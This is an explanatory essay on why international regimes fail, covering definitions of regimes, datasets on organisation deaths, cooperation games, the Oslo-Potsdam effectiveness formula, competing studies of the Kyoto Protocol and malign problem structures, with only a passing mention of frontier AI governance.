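# Why international regimes fail: how analysts diagnose the causes, and what the diagnosis says about frontier AI

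## What is an international regime, and what counts as failure?

Governments have made joint rules for trade, fisheries, shared rivers, the treatment of diplomats and the protection of the ozone layer. Political scientists call such a set of rules an international regime. Some regimes have worked for more than a century, while others collapsed within a few years or never changed what states did. Scholars of international relations have long studied why regimes fail. The question now also comes up in the debate on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), where sceptics of an international agreement point to the failure of earlier ones. How much those cases prove depends on what failed in each, and people use "failure" for several different events.

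### Regimes, treaties and organisations

An international regime is usually defined, following Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which states' expectations converge in one field of their relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are general rights and obligations, and rules are specific commands and prohibitions. Decision-making procedures are the practices by which states make and carry out joint decisions.

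The trade regime that Western states built after 1945 has all of these layers. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zurn, 1995) gives its principle as "embedded liberalism", the idea that states should open markets but also cushion the disruption at home. This principle led to the norm that states should lower trade barriers on condition that others do the same. It is hard to tell whether a given state has broken such a general norm, but the rules, such as a timetable for cutting tariffs in one industry, are concrete enough to check.

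A regime may rest on several treaties or on none. Levy and colleagues count the balance of power in nineteenth-century Europe as a "tacit" regime because states regularly referred to its informal rules and mostly kept them. But not every bargain is a regime. During the Korean War, the belligerents observed certain restraints, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries. Krasner reports the political scientist Robert Jervis's view that these restraints were not a regime, because each side held back only while doing so served its short-term interest.

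An organisation, by contrast, is a material thing with offices, staff and a budget. It may administer a regime, but the regime may outlive it, so a count of dissolved organisations is not quite a count of regimes that have ended. For example, when states dissolved the International Refugee Organization in 1952, the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees took on many of its activities (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2018, *Death of international organizations*).

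Krasner also distinguishes three things that can happen to a regime. If states alter rules or procedures but keep the principles and norms, the change is within the regime. If they abandon the principles and norms, the regime itself has changed or disappeared. If practice drifts away from the rules, the regime has weakened. Spying under diplomatic cover weakens the regime that protects envoys, but the secrecy shows that the spies' governments still accept its norms. The groups that seized American diplomats with the Iranian government's approval openly challenged those norms.

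### Outputs, outcomes and impacts

Researchers judge a regime at three levels. *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (Young, 2011) describes outputs as the regulations and infrastructure that put a regime into practice, and outcomes as changes in the behaviour of those whose conduct affects the problem. The third level, usually called impact, is the effect on the problem itself.

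A regime can do well at one level and badly at the next. Suppose the member states of a fishery regime agree on catch quotas and set up a scientific committee. These are outputs. Their fleets then fish less, which is an outcome. But the stock may keep shrinking because the quotas were too generous, boats from non-member states moved in, or the water warmed. Young cites a dataset of 37 environmental cases, some of them components of a larger regime, in which half produced changes in behaviour and only 35 per cent played a significant role in solving the problem.

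A regime's effectiveness is how far it changes behaviour or reduces the problem, compared with an estimate of what would have happened without it (the no-regime counterfactual). Compliance is a poor guide to effectiveness, because states comply fully with a rule that only requires what they already do. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues therefore warn in *Intergovernmental Institutions* that high compliance need not go with high effectiveness.

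### Kinds of failure

States can fail to create a regime at all. They may negotiate without reaching an agreement, or sign one that never enters into force. Such cases leave little trace, and a dataset of existing organisations cannot include them.

An agreement may also take effect and change nothing, sometimes because states promised only what they already meant to do, and sometimes because they made substantial promises and ignored them. Levy and colleagues use the term "dead letter regimes" for explicit rules on which expectations never converged. They mention the many truces of the Bosnian war as a reason to doubt that written rules alone show that a regime exists.

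Decay is different because the regime worked at first. Under a 1911 treaty, Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop hunting fur seals in the North Pacific. Mitchell and colleagues call the treaty effective, and Young lists the regime among those that succeeded for a time and then declined or collapsed. Explaining decay therefore requires a cause that changed. A condition present throughout, such as the absence of a world government, cannot by itself explain both the regime's success and its later decline.

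Other regimes still exist formally but are inactive. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement among North African states, went dormant four months after its founding, though meetings continued until 1994, when Libya refused to take over the rotating presidency. A 2001 summit collapsed after the Moroccan foreign minister stayed away, and the members did not meet in full again until 2012.

A regime can also be active and still fail if it serves someone else's purpose. Gray, in *Are we witnessing the collapse of the global order?*, observes that governments sometimes take over flagging organisations and use them for patronage, perks or regional dominance. The general term for this is capture, in which a narrow interest, by its own efforts, steadily directs a regime away from its public purpose.

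Last, states may dissolve the regime or its organisation, as the members of the Warsaw Pact did in 1991. Dissolution is the easiest of these events to date, but it is easy to misread because it does not always mean that cooperation has broken down. The European Coal and Steel Community ended in 2002 because its founding treaty expired, and two European space organisations disappeared in 1975 because they merged into the European Space Agency.

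### How often organisations die or fall idle

There is no count of failed regimes as such, only counts of organisations, and these vary widely with the definition.

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined seventy economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. Each had more than two member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, and each aimed at free trade among its members or something more ambitious. Gray classified each organisation year by year as alive, dead or a "zombie". An organisation counted as dead in any year in which the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it or listed it as inactive. If it was active, Gray compared the trade among its members with the prediction of a gravity model, a standard equation that estimates trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. Organisations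 that met at least once and whose members traded at least as much as predicted counted as alive. Those that kept meeting while their members traded less than predicted counted as zombies. About 52 per cent were alive, nearly 38 per cent were zombies and about 10 per cent were dead. Because the coding is annual and an organisation can move between categories, these shares are best read as describing the group over the whole period, not the final fate of each organisation.

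The zombie category needs care, because trade can fall short for reasons that no secretariat controls, and an organisation may have taken on other work. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade but turned to security in 1990 and, in a view Gray reports, built the most effective peacekeeping structure in Africa. Gray controls for such changes of mission in additional tests, and has since softened the vocabulary. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026) distinguishes life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. It argues that stagnation is not necessarily failure, because regular meetings can preserve legal authority and institutional memory until political conditions improve.

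In 2018, Gray attributed the differences to staff. Organisations did better when their secretariats had real autonomy and were in cities attractive enough to draw good people. Gray measured a city's attractiveness by the hardship pay the US State Department sets for it. One objection is that states might put organisations they expect little from in unattractive cities. Gray replies that governments would be unlikely to rent a building and hire staff for a body they thought doomed, and that a city's attractiveness can change after it is chosen. Guyana was relatively prosperous when the Caribbean Community placed its secretariat in Georgetown, but crime and poverty later made recruitment difficult. The reply is plausible, though the evidence is still a correlation.

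Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied a much broader set of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. To qualify, an organisation needed at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of these organisations (39 per cent) had ceased to exist.

| How the organisation ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 |
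| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It lapsed, with more than ten years of inactivity | 48 |
| It merged with or passed into another organisation | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |
| Unknown | 6 |

(The published counts add up to 217, one short of the total.) The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within two decades of founding. Organisations ended more often around times of political upheaval. Of those in existence, 29 per cent ended in the 1940s and 18 per cent in the 1990s, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s.

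The failure rate is 39 per cent only if a replacement or a merger counts as a failure. Dissolution, lapse and expiry together account for 110 of the 561 organisations, or about 20 per cent. But an unknown number of the 343 survivors do nothing useful, since Eilstrup-Sangiovanni did not try to measure vitality across two centuries. The 39 per cent is consistent with Gray's 10 per cent dead, because Gray looked at one type of organisation after 1948 and recorded each one's condition every year, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recorded whether an organisation had ended by 2015.

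### Why states that could all gain may still fail

Game theory gives the standard account of how cooperation can fail even when every state would benefit from it. Four simple games recur in the literature. Each table below shows one game between two states, A and B. The first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

In the prisoner's dilemma each state can restrain itself (by fishing less, say) or cheat.

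| | B restrains itself | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains by cheating whatever B does. If B shows restraint, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B cheats, A gets 2 instead of 1. The same holds for B, so both cheat and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had shown restraint.

In a coordination game with conflicting preferences, neither state faces this kind of temptation. Both want a common technical standard, but A prefers standard X and B prefers standard Y.

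| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts X** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A adopts Y** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

The two sides disagree over which standard to choose. Once they have chosen one, neither gains by departing from it, so the agreement needs little policing. Bodies that standardise telecommunications and post are among the longest-lived in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data.

The stag hunt, or assurance game, is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but can each catch a hare alone.

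| | B cooperates | B goes alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A goes alone** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the two sides do best when both cooperate, and neither wants to cheat on a partner who cooperates. Doubt can still ruin cooperation, because if A suspects that B will go alone, A does better to go alone too.

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

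| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A stands firm** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each wants the other to give way, but if neither does, both suffer the worst result. Krasner cites Arthur Stein, another contributor to the same volume, who argues that regimes can matter here because they help states avoid a disaster that acting independently could cause. All four games leave room for joint gain, but Krasner argues that regimes are irrelevant where states care only about being ahead of one another.

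With many states, the prisoner's dilemma becomes the problem of free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. Suppose ten states share a polluted sea. Each state that cleans up pays 5 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all clean up, each gains 10 and pays 5, for a net gain of 5. A state that leaves the work to the other nine gains 9 and pays nothing. Since every state has this same incentive, the sea may stay dirty.

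States, however, meet repeatedly. The weight they give to later payoffs when they decide what to do now is called the shadow of the future. If the numbers in the earlier prisoner's dilemma are amounts, and a state values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's, then lasting mutual restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets 4 this year and, if the other side responds by cheating in every later year, 2 in each of those years, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. Patient states can therefore sustain an agreement that no court enforces, provided that each can see the other's cheating and expects retaliation for its own.

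### The rival explanations

Analysts offer six competing explanations when a regime fails. The first is that the problem was malign, meaning that states had incentives to act against the joint solution, whereas in a benign problem their incentives favour it. The second is weak enforcement, where violations went unnoticed or unpunished and promises lost their value. The third is the lack of a leader, meaning a state or group of states able and willing to bear the costs of the regime. The fourth is a loss of legitimacy, where governments or publics stopped believing that the institution had a right to rule. The fifth is capture, where a narrow interest used the regime for its own ends. The sixth is poor design, where negotiators chose the wrong features, for instance in membership, voting, monitoring or exit.

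## How can anyone tell whether a regime made a difference?

All six explanations assume that the regime failed, but the state of the problem is poor evidence of whether it did. A European regime against acid rain covered both Belarus and Portugal. Between 1980 and 1993, sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 41 per cent in Belarus and rose by 13 per cent in Portugal. Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000), asked an expert on the regime how each country's emissions would have changed without it. The expert estimated that they would have fallen by 40 per cent in Belarus and risen by 20 per cent in Portugal. If these estimates are right, the regime made more difference in Portugal (7 percentage points) than in Belarus (1 point), even though Portugal's emissions rose.

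It would be easy to make the same mistake about Eastern Europe as a whole. Its sulphur emissions fell sharply in the decade after a 1985 treaty, but Helm and Sprinz (1999) point out in an earlier version of the study that virtually all of that drop might have come from the collapse of the region's economies.

### The Oslo-Potsdam formula

A verdict on a regime therefore compares what happened with something that did not happen. In 1992 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal proposed two such comparisons. One sets the actual result against the no-regime counterfactual and shows whether the regime mattered. The other sets it against the collective optimum, the best result the states could have reached together, and shows whether they solved the problem. Helm and Sprinz combined the two in a single score, now known as the Oslo-Potsdam solution:

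E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

AP is actual performance, NR is what performance would have been without the regime (the no-regime counterfactual), and CO is the collective optimum. All three are measured in the same unit, such as the percentage by which emissions fell. The denominator (CO − NR) is the improvement a perfect regime would have brought, and the numerator (AP − NR) is the improvement the actual regime brought. E is normally between 0 (no effect) and 1 (a perfect regime).

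Suppose the members of a regime cut their emissions by 30 per cent. Without the regime they would have cut them by 10 per cent, and a perfect regime would have produced a cut of 60 per cent. The regime's effectiveness is then E = (30 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.40. If the members would have cut by 25 per cent on their own, E falls to 5/35, or 0.14, even though their actual emissions are the same. If they would have cut by 35 per cent on their own, E is −0.20, which means the regime made matters worse.

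Scores are least reliable when NR and CO are close together. One extra percentage point of actual performance raises E by 1/(CO − NR), or 0.02 when the benchmarks are 50 points apart and 0.10 when they are 10 points apart.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The simplest baseline is the situation just before the regime began. It is reliable only over short periods, because other things change too, and Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal add in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003) that a regime can't be expected to achieve much in a very short period. Extrapolating the earlier trend is somewhat better. If emissions were already falling by 2 per cent a year, only a faster fall would be evidence that the regime helped. But an analyst who extended Eastern Europe's trend from 1985 would have missed the events of 1989. Analysts can partly correct such errors by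 rerunning an old forecast with the actual figures for economic growth and population.

Game theory supplies a baseline that does not depend on trends. In a non-cooperative equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, each state does what is best for itself given what the others do. With air pollution, this means that a state reduces emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the damage that tonne does at home. Damage abroad does not enter the calculation. State i stops where

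MCᵢ = tᵢᵢ × Dᵢ

Here MCᵢ is country i's cost of avoiding one more tonne of emissions, tᵢᵢ is the share of its emissions that lands on its own territory, and Dᵢ is the damage done by each additional tonne that lands there. Suppose 40 per cent of a country's sulphur lands at home, the rest lands on its neighbours, and each tonne does €100 of damage wherever it lands. Acting alone, the country will pay up to €40 to avoid emitting a tonne.

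There are almost no reliable damage figures, however, so researchers often ask specialists what governments would have done without the regime. Experts can consider things that no model includes, such as a change of government or a new technology. Nobody can check their answers, but averaging across experts with different loyalties removes some of the personal bias.

A newer technique, synthetic control, builds the baseline from other countries. The analyst takes a weighted average of countries that the regime did not bind, choosing the weights so that the average matches the bound country's emissions before the regime began. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Isaksen (2018), who applied the method to a global dataset on emissions, notes that it requires a long record from before the regime and a large pool of possible comparison countries.

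### Estimating the best possible result

A collective optimum is an outcome at which no state can gain further without another losing. Usually many outcomes meet that test, so the analyst has to pick one. Helm and Sprinz use a cost-benefit model and pick the outcome with the lowest total cost, counting both the damage and the expense of avoiding it, for all countries together. Each state then takes account of the damage its emissions do everywhere:

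MCᵢ = Σⱼ tᵢⱼ × Dⱼ

The sum includes every country j on which i's pollution falls. In the example above, the country should now pay up to €100 to avoid a tonne, instead of €40. This optimum puts the cuts wherever they are cheapest, regardless of fairness.

Experts can also rank cases. The team behind the Oslo-Seattle dataset looked for the technically best solution, using the best outside scientific estimates where it could and otherwise relying on the judgement of the specialist on each case. It recorded the results on an ordinal scale, which puts cases in order without measuring the distances between them. Ranking is much easier than applying an economic model, but the results can't be used in the formula the way percentages can.

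Natural thresholds are another candidate. For acid rain, scientists estimate "critical loads", the amounts of pollution below which sensitive ecosystems suffer no significant harm. Many problems have no such threshold, and where one exists, reaching it may cost more than it is worth. Helm and Sprinz give the example of a worldwide defence against asteroids, which most people would welcome in principle but which seems far too expensive.

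The treaty's own target is a bad benchmark because a regime would score well just by setting modest targets. Compliance is a poor guide to effectiveness for the same reason.

### Two treaties on acid rain

Helm and Sprinz applied the formula to two protocols under the European convention on air pollution. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its parties to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by at least 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required its parties to bring nitrogen oxide emissions to or below their 1987 level by the end of 1994.

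For sulphur, research teams in ten countries interviewed at least one senior expert each from government, environmental groups and universities, and asked by what percentage their government would have cut emissions without the regime. A long-standing specialist on the regime answered the same question for every country, and Helm and Sprinz averaged the answers where they differed. For nitrogen, they had only the specialist's estimates.

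Helm and Sprinz then worked backwards from these answers. If a government would have cut its emissions by 29 per cent on its own (the figure for Britain), the cost of cutting the last tonne shows how much it valued avoiding damage at home. They combined these values for all countries, including those that had not signed a protocol, with data on how the wind carries pollution across borders, and calculated the cuts that would have minimised the total cost for Europe.

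| | Sulphur dioxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Cut without the regime (NR) | 41% | 11% |
| Actual cut (AP) | 49% | 14% |
| Optimal cut (CO) | 62% | 21% |
| Effectiveness score (E) | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Change in E for one more point of AP | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| E with linear damage | 0.24 | 0.11 |

(The rounded percentages give 0.38 and 0.30.) Europe's sulphur emissions fell by far more than the 30 per cent in the protocol, but the experts estimated that 41 of the 49 points would have come without any regime. A study of compliance would probably have reported a great success.

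The last row of the table shows how the scores depend on an assumption about harm. Helm and Sprinz assumed that each additional tonne of pollution above the critical load does more harm than the one before, so a country gains less from further cuts once its neighbours have cut their emissions. If every tonne does the same harm instead, the optimal cuts rise to 76 and 45 per cent, and the scores fall. They consider that version less realistic because it ignores how much cleaner the air has already become. The scores are above zero and well below one in both versions, and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise conclusion.

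The results for single countries are less reliable. Austria, Norway and Sweden cut more sulphur than the optimum required of them. Much of their pollution came from abroad, so they could have cut less if their neighbours had done their part. In both Italy and Bulgaria, the two benchmarks for nitrogen are so close together that a change of one percentage point in actual performance shifts the score by more than the full scale from 0 to 1. An earlier qualitative assessment by the political scientist Marc Levy agreed with Helm and Sprinz about the Soviet Union and Denmark, but not about Spain or Portugal, so the Portuguese example at the start of this section is best read as an illustration of the logic.

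### Young's objections

Young criticized the formula in 2001, partly because of its baseline. A game may have several Nash equilibria, and analysts cannot always tell from the theory which one states would have reached. Young also thought that the equilibrium describes a worst case, in which states do not coordinate at all, so using it as the baseline exaggerates what regimes contribute. A game among governments also leaves out population, technology and economic growth, which affect the problem too.

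He called the optimum a contested concept, since economists and ecologists will disagree about what is best. He also disliked measuring a regime on a single dimension, because the score would omit its effects on the distribution of wealth and on what governments learn. A regime could score well on emissions while its side effects left the world worse off. One such side effect is carbon leakage, where production and its emissions move to countries without targets. Tran (2020), in *International Environmental Agreement and Trade in Environmental Goods*, lists leakage among the common criticisms of the Kyoto Protocol.

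Hovi and his co-authors concede that multiple equilibria are a real difficulty. They deny assuming a worst case, at least in the air-pollution scores, because the experts knew how much states had cooperated before the regime and could allow for it. They accept that the formula leaves things out, but reply that all theories in political science do, and that Young offers no better alternative. Their main defence is that researchers mostly want to know whether effectiveness rises or falls when something changes, such as a rule on penalties. If the baseline is wrong by about the same amount before and after the change, researchers can still get the direction right.

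This defence works better for judging one regime over a few years than for comparing regimes, because equal errors in the baseline do not produce equal errors in the score. If the experts' baseline was three points too low for both air-pollution treaties, correcting it without changing the optimum lowers the sulphur score from 0.38 to 0.28 and the nitrogen score from 0.30 to zero.

Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, granted that the formula has conceptual merits but argued that the revised version solved neither the baseline problem nor the optimum problem. He was not persuaded that a faulty measure is better than none. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003) replied in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* that the method is imperfect but not fundamentally flawed. They added that most of the alternatives estimate only whether a regime made a difference, not whether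 it solved the problem. They are right about this, though a researcher who can estimate the difference but not the optimum may do better to report only the difference.

Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, argues that the formula measures one moment and should cover the whole period in which the regime operates. Suppose that in an early year a regime brings a cut of 10 per cent, when the cut would have been 0 without it and the optimum is 50. Its score is 0.20. In a later year the cut is 50 per cent, when it would have been 20 without the regime and the optimum is 60, so the score is 0.75. Over both years, the regime achieved 40 of a possible 90 percentage points of improvement, which gives a score of 0.44. If an analyst discounts the future, as economists do, and gives the later year half the weight of the earlier one, the score is 0.36.

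Grundig would also count what states lose while they negotiate. If talks delayed this regime by a period in which the optimum was again 50 and nobody cut anything, the undiscounted score would fall to 40/140, or 0.29. Finally, he would count the harm that present policy causes in later years, such as the warming from greenhouse gases that states continue to emit.

### One protocol, two verdicts

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 37 industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions of six greenhouse gases to an average of 5.2 per cent below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. Critics often call it a failure compared with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Economists who have estimated the Kyoto Protocol's effect disagree about whether it had any.

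Carbon dioxide emissions stayed fairly stable in countries with Kyoto targets but grew fast elsewhere, especially after 2000. The treaty may explain this gap, but so may other differences between the countries that ratified it and those that did not. To separate the two explanations, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *What a Difference Kyoto Made*, looked for something that predicts ratification without directly influencing emissions. They chose membership of the International Criminal Court, which had raised similar worries about national sovereignty. Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, report that later work by Aichele and Felbermayr and another study put the reduction in carbon dioxide emissions at 7 to 10 per cent.

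Almer and Winkler regard that estimate as spurious. Emissions in the two groups of countries were already on different paths before 1997, so the gap would have widened even without Kyoto. Some of the earlier studies also included Eastern Europe, where emissions had fallen because of economic collapse rather than the treaty.

They used synthetic control instead, for 15 Western countries one at a time. They built two synthetic versions of each country, one from middle- and high-income countries without binding targets and one from American states, since the United States never ratified. To judge whether the gap between a country and its synthetic version was more than chance, they ran the same analysis on places without targets, as if those had ratified, and measured the gaps. They counted a country's gap as significant only if it was larger, relative to the fit before ratification, than all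 19 of these placebo gaps.

No country showed a significant reduction in any year when compared with other countries. When the comparison was with American states, the only significant reduction was Belgium's in 2005, at 12 per cent. Emissions were significantly higher than the double's in 26 cases, across ten countries and nine years. The findings hardly changed when Almer and Winkler dated the effect from 1997 or 2004 instead of the year of ratification. To check that the method can detect a large shock, they applied it to Poland after 1989. By 2000, Polish emissions were below the double's by 42 per cent of Poland's 1989 emissions on one comparison and 63 per cent on the other.

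Some of the doubles are odd. Synthetic Britain was 55 per cent Singapore, with the remainder from Macao, the United States, Albania and Gabon. By 2010 Britain's real emissions exceeded those of its double by 54 per cent of the base-year level. It is hard to believe that a climate treaty raised emissions that much, and the gap was not statistically significant. The doubles built from American states fit better, but Nevada made up 93 per cent of Spain's and all of Portugal's, so a single event there, such as the closure of a large power station, would shift the baseline for both countries. Almer and Winkler still found almost no reductions when they repeated the analysis without Nevada and Delaware, which makes their overall negative result more reliable than their estimates for particular countries.

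The conclusion also changed slightly between versions. The first version, *The Effect of Kyoto Emission Targets on Domestic CO2 Emissions*, covered seven countries and could rule out a zero effect only for Britain. The 2017 journal article, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, reports "very little evidence" of a reduction.

Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, reached the opposite conclusion using a related technique, generalised synthetic control. It fits one statistical model to the countries without targets, uses the model to project what each country with a target would have emitted without one, and averages the differences between projected and actual emissions. Maamoun estimated that greenhouse gas emissions in the ratifying countries were about 7 per cent lower than they would have been without Kyoto. Climate Foresight's interview *Yes, it was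 a success* reports the same figure.

Part of the disagreement comes from testing countries singly rather than as a group. Before ratification, Almer and Winkler's doubles typically missed a country's real emissions by between 2 and 19 per cent of the base-year level. Errors of that size could easily hide a true reduction of 7 per cent in a single country, even if it still showed up in an average across countries. This cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Almer and Winkler found emissions slightly above the baseline on average. The baselines also differ. Maamoun counted greenhouse gases while Almer and Winkler counted only carbon dioxide, and the two studies used different places for comparison and weighted them differently.

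Neither design captures everything Kyoto may have done. One provision let industrialised countries meet part of their targets by paying for emissions cuts in developing countries. If that lowered emissions in the comparison countries, both studies understate Kyoto's effect. Almer and Winkler note that researchers would need a second Earth without the treaty to measure its full influence, including any effect on public awareness around the world.

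Later research has narrowed the question but not settled it. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the EU's carbon market reduced CO2 emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent, compared with a world without carbon markets. This is almost half the reduction EU governments had promised under Kyoto. Whether Kyoto deserves the credit depends on whether the EU would have created the market without it.

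The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. In Climate Foresight's *No, it wasn’t successful*, Winkler argues that nobody will ever have a definitive answer but that any reductions were minimal. Maamoun thinks the world would have been worse off without the protocol but agrees that its targets were not ambitious enough. The formula can measure this difference. If the optimum was a cut of 35 per cent from the no-Kyoto level, an effect of 7 per cent scores 0.20 and no effect scores zero.

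## Which problems are hard for states to solve together, and why?

In the acid-rain example, a country acting alone would pay only €40 to avoid a tonne of sulphur that did €100 of damage, because the wind carried most of it abroad. That gap is part of what political scientists call the problem structure, the pattern of interests, power and knowledge that states face before any regime exists. A regime may fail because the structure of its problem made cooperation hard, in which case better rules might not have saved it.

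### What makes a problem malign

Underdal, who proposed the two benchmarks behind the Oslo-Potsdam formula, also gave the best-known account of malign problems. His account centres on incongruity, a mismatch between the costs and benefits a state counts when it decides and the costs and benefits to everyone. The country in the example bears the whole cost of a filter and gets 40 per cent of the benefit. Competition can also create incongruity, since a government that makes its factories buy filters may lose business to countries that do not. In a benign problem, the two sets of costs and benefits roughly match. For example, a captain who follows the common rule about which side to pass on protects both his own ship and the other one.

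Asymmetry makes an incongruous problem harder to solve. On a shared sea, each polluter is also a victim, so each state can agree to cut its pollution in return for cuts by the others. On a river, the upstream state gains nothing when the downstream state stops polluting, so the downstream state has to offer money, make threats or find another issue to bargain over. Mitchell and colleagues report that negotiations are easier when states pollute each other than when the pollution flows only one way.

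Underdal also looked at whether disputes divide states along the same lines, a pattern he called cumulative cleavages. Suppose the upstream state would lose 3 from a clean river but gain 5 from a deal on port access. The two states can then agree to both deals as a package. If the upstream state would lose from both, a package does not help, and each new dispute between the two states makes the next bargain harder.

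### Coordination and collaboration

In *Coordination and collaboration*, Stein (1982) sorted problems by the kind of agreement they require. In a dilemma of common interests, such as the prisoner's dilemma, states need collaboration, with ways to watch for cheating and ensure compliance. Coffee exporters' agreements to limit supply need this because each exporter would like to sell more at the high price that the others' restraint creates.

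In a dilemma of common aversions, states want to avoid the same bad outcome but may disagree about which alternative is best. For example, two countries that broadcast on the same frequency drown each other out, but each might prefer that the other move. States in this position need only coordination, which is self-enforcing. Stein calls a rule self-enforcing only if a state that breaks it suffers at once from its own action. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma does not qualify, because a state that cheats suffers only later, and only if others retaliate. Stein also doubted that states could rely on repetition without a formal agreement, because states can disappear and the stakes are often so high that fear of exploitation leads them to cheat first.

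In Chicken, the two sides can either coordinate on who yields or collaborate so that both do. Collaboration needs policing because each side would still rather stand firm while the other yields. The distinction between coordination and collaboration helps predict how much monitoring an agreement will need, but it is less useful for predicting whether states will reach one. James Fearon has objected that all cooperation problems share a single structure.

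### Total effort, the weakest contributor and the best effort

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett asked instead how states' separate contributions to a global public good combine to produce a result. Global public goods benefit every country, and no country can be excluded from them. Suppose three states contribute 5, 3 and 0 units of effort.

| The good depends on | Result | Example |
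|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 8 | Limiting climate change |
| The weakest contributor | 0 | Eradicating polio |
| One best effort | 5 | Deflecting an asteroid |

Free riding is worst for goods that depend on states' total effort, such as cleaning up the polluted sea shared by ten states. No small state can block success, so each has an excuse to do nothing. A reviewer of *Why Cooperate?* observes that Monaco and Montenegro could stay out of climate cooperation without preventing it.

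Eradicating a disease is different because one country where the virus still circulates can reinfect the others. Suppose vaccination costs each of ten states 5 and eradication is worth 20 to each. If the other nine vaccinate, the tenth gains 15 by joining them and nothing by refusing, so it has no reason to free ride. This is the stag hunt with ten players, plus the danger that one of them may be unable to do its part. The preface to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) suggests that smallpox may have been eradicated only because of a break in Sudan's civil war, which the World Health Organization had no power to stop. In the same volume, Barrett warns that the economic case for eradicating polio depends on whether countries can eventually stop vaccinating, which may be technically impossible.

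One capable country is enough to deflect an asteroid. If deflection costs €10 billion and would save that country €100 billion, the country will pay even if everyone else contributes nothing. But if several countries are capable, each may wait for another to pay.

Barrett and Underdal have different asymmetries in mind, so Barrett's claim that asymmetries among countries make public goods easier to supply only seems to contradict Underdal. On the shared sea, cleaning up costs a state 5. A state will act alone if its coast is so long that its own clean-up brings it 6 instead of 1. An unequal share of the benefit can therefore help, provided the state that gains most is also able to act, but on a river the state that gains most from cleaner water cannot clean it.

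### The Oslo-Seattle project

Someone who already knows how a regime turned out can fit it into almost any of these categories, so the categories need to be tested against many cases. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell argued that the case studies and game theory that had dominated the field could not convincingly show which institutional arrangements worked better.

In *Environmental Regime Effectiveness*, Miles, Andresen and colleagues (2002) compared fourteen regimes in what became known as the Oslo-Seattle project. Twelve were environmental, and the other two dealt with satellite telecommunications and nuclear non-proliferation. Fourteen cases are too few for statistics, so the team divided the regimes into components and into phases before and after major changes, which produced 44 cases. Of these, 37 were usable for studying effectiveness, and they are the 37 that Young cites.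 Team members wrote case studies and used them to score 33 variables on ordinal scales. They scored malignancy by how the parties themselves saw the problem, from 1 (predominantly benign) to 4 (strongly malign).

The project's core model explains effectiveness by the nature of the problem and the capacity to solve it. A problem can be hard because it is malign or poorly understood. Capacity combines the institutional setting, the distribution of power, and the skill and energy of the leading participants. These factors may influence effectiveness directly or through the level of collaboration, meaning how far states put functions such as monitoring under joint control.

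Miles and colleagues judged four regimes effective, including those on the ozone layer and Pacific tuna, and five ineffective, including those on whaling and oil pollution from ships. Overall, regimes did better than the model predicted.

By the project's figures, states had a 95 per cent chance of improving their behaviour to a significant or major degree when a high-capacity system faced a non-malign problem that was fairly well understood. The chance was 11 per cent when a low-capacity system faced a malign and highly uncertain problem. Capacity, malignancy and uncertainty all differ between these two situations, so the figures do not show how much malignancy matters by itself.

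The researchers were surprised to find that malignancy alone was not critical to a regime's effectiveness. Regimes facing malignant problems did much worse, both in changing behaviour and in approaching the collective optimum, when uncertainty was high than when states understood the problem well.

### A second set of regimes

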